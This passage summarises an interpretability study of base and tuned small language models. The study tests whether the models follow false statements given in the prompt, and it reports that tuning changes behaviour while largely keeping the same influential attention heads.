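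Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied a case where tuning changes behaviour a great deal. They gave models false statements such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball" and checked whether the models then answered from the prompt or from memory. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement:

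| Model | Short statement, base | Short statement, tuned | Detailed passage, base | Detailed passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false claim, though not one that came with a convincing passage. But when Pandere and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they affected the choice between the two answers, eight or nine of the top ten were the same before and after tuning. The connections changed more, with 28 to 38 of the top 50 in common. The behavioural results in the first half of the table could therefore lead a reader to guess wrongly that the tuned models use different heads.

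Ablation supported the ranking. In the base models, suppressing five heads that favoured the prompt's answer reduced the rate at which the models followed the false statement by 83 percentage points in Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Removing random heads from the later layers had almost no effect. Amplifying or suppressing the selected heads also shifted the answers in the predicted direction in all six models, including the tuned ones.

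Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly adjusts how much existing heads contribute. They expect tools developed on a base model, such as methods for steering its heads, to work on the tuned version too. The high overlap makes the base model's heads a sensible place to start, but the comparisons between versions of a task showed that circuits can share many components and still transfer poorly. Researchers would also need to recalibrate the strength of an intervention. Suppressing the heads that favour the prompt had smaller effects in the tuned models, at least partly because these models followed short false statements less often to begin with.
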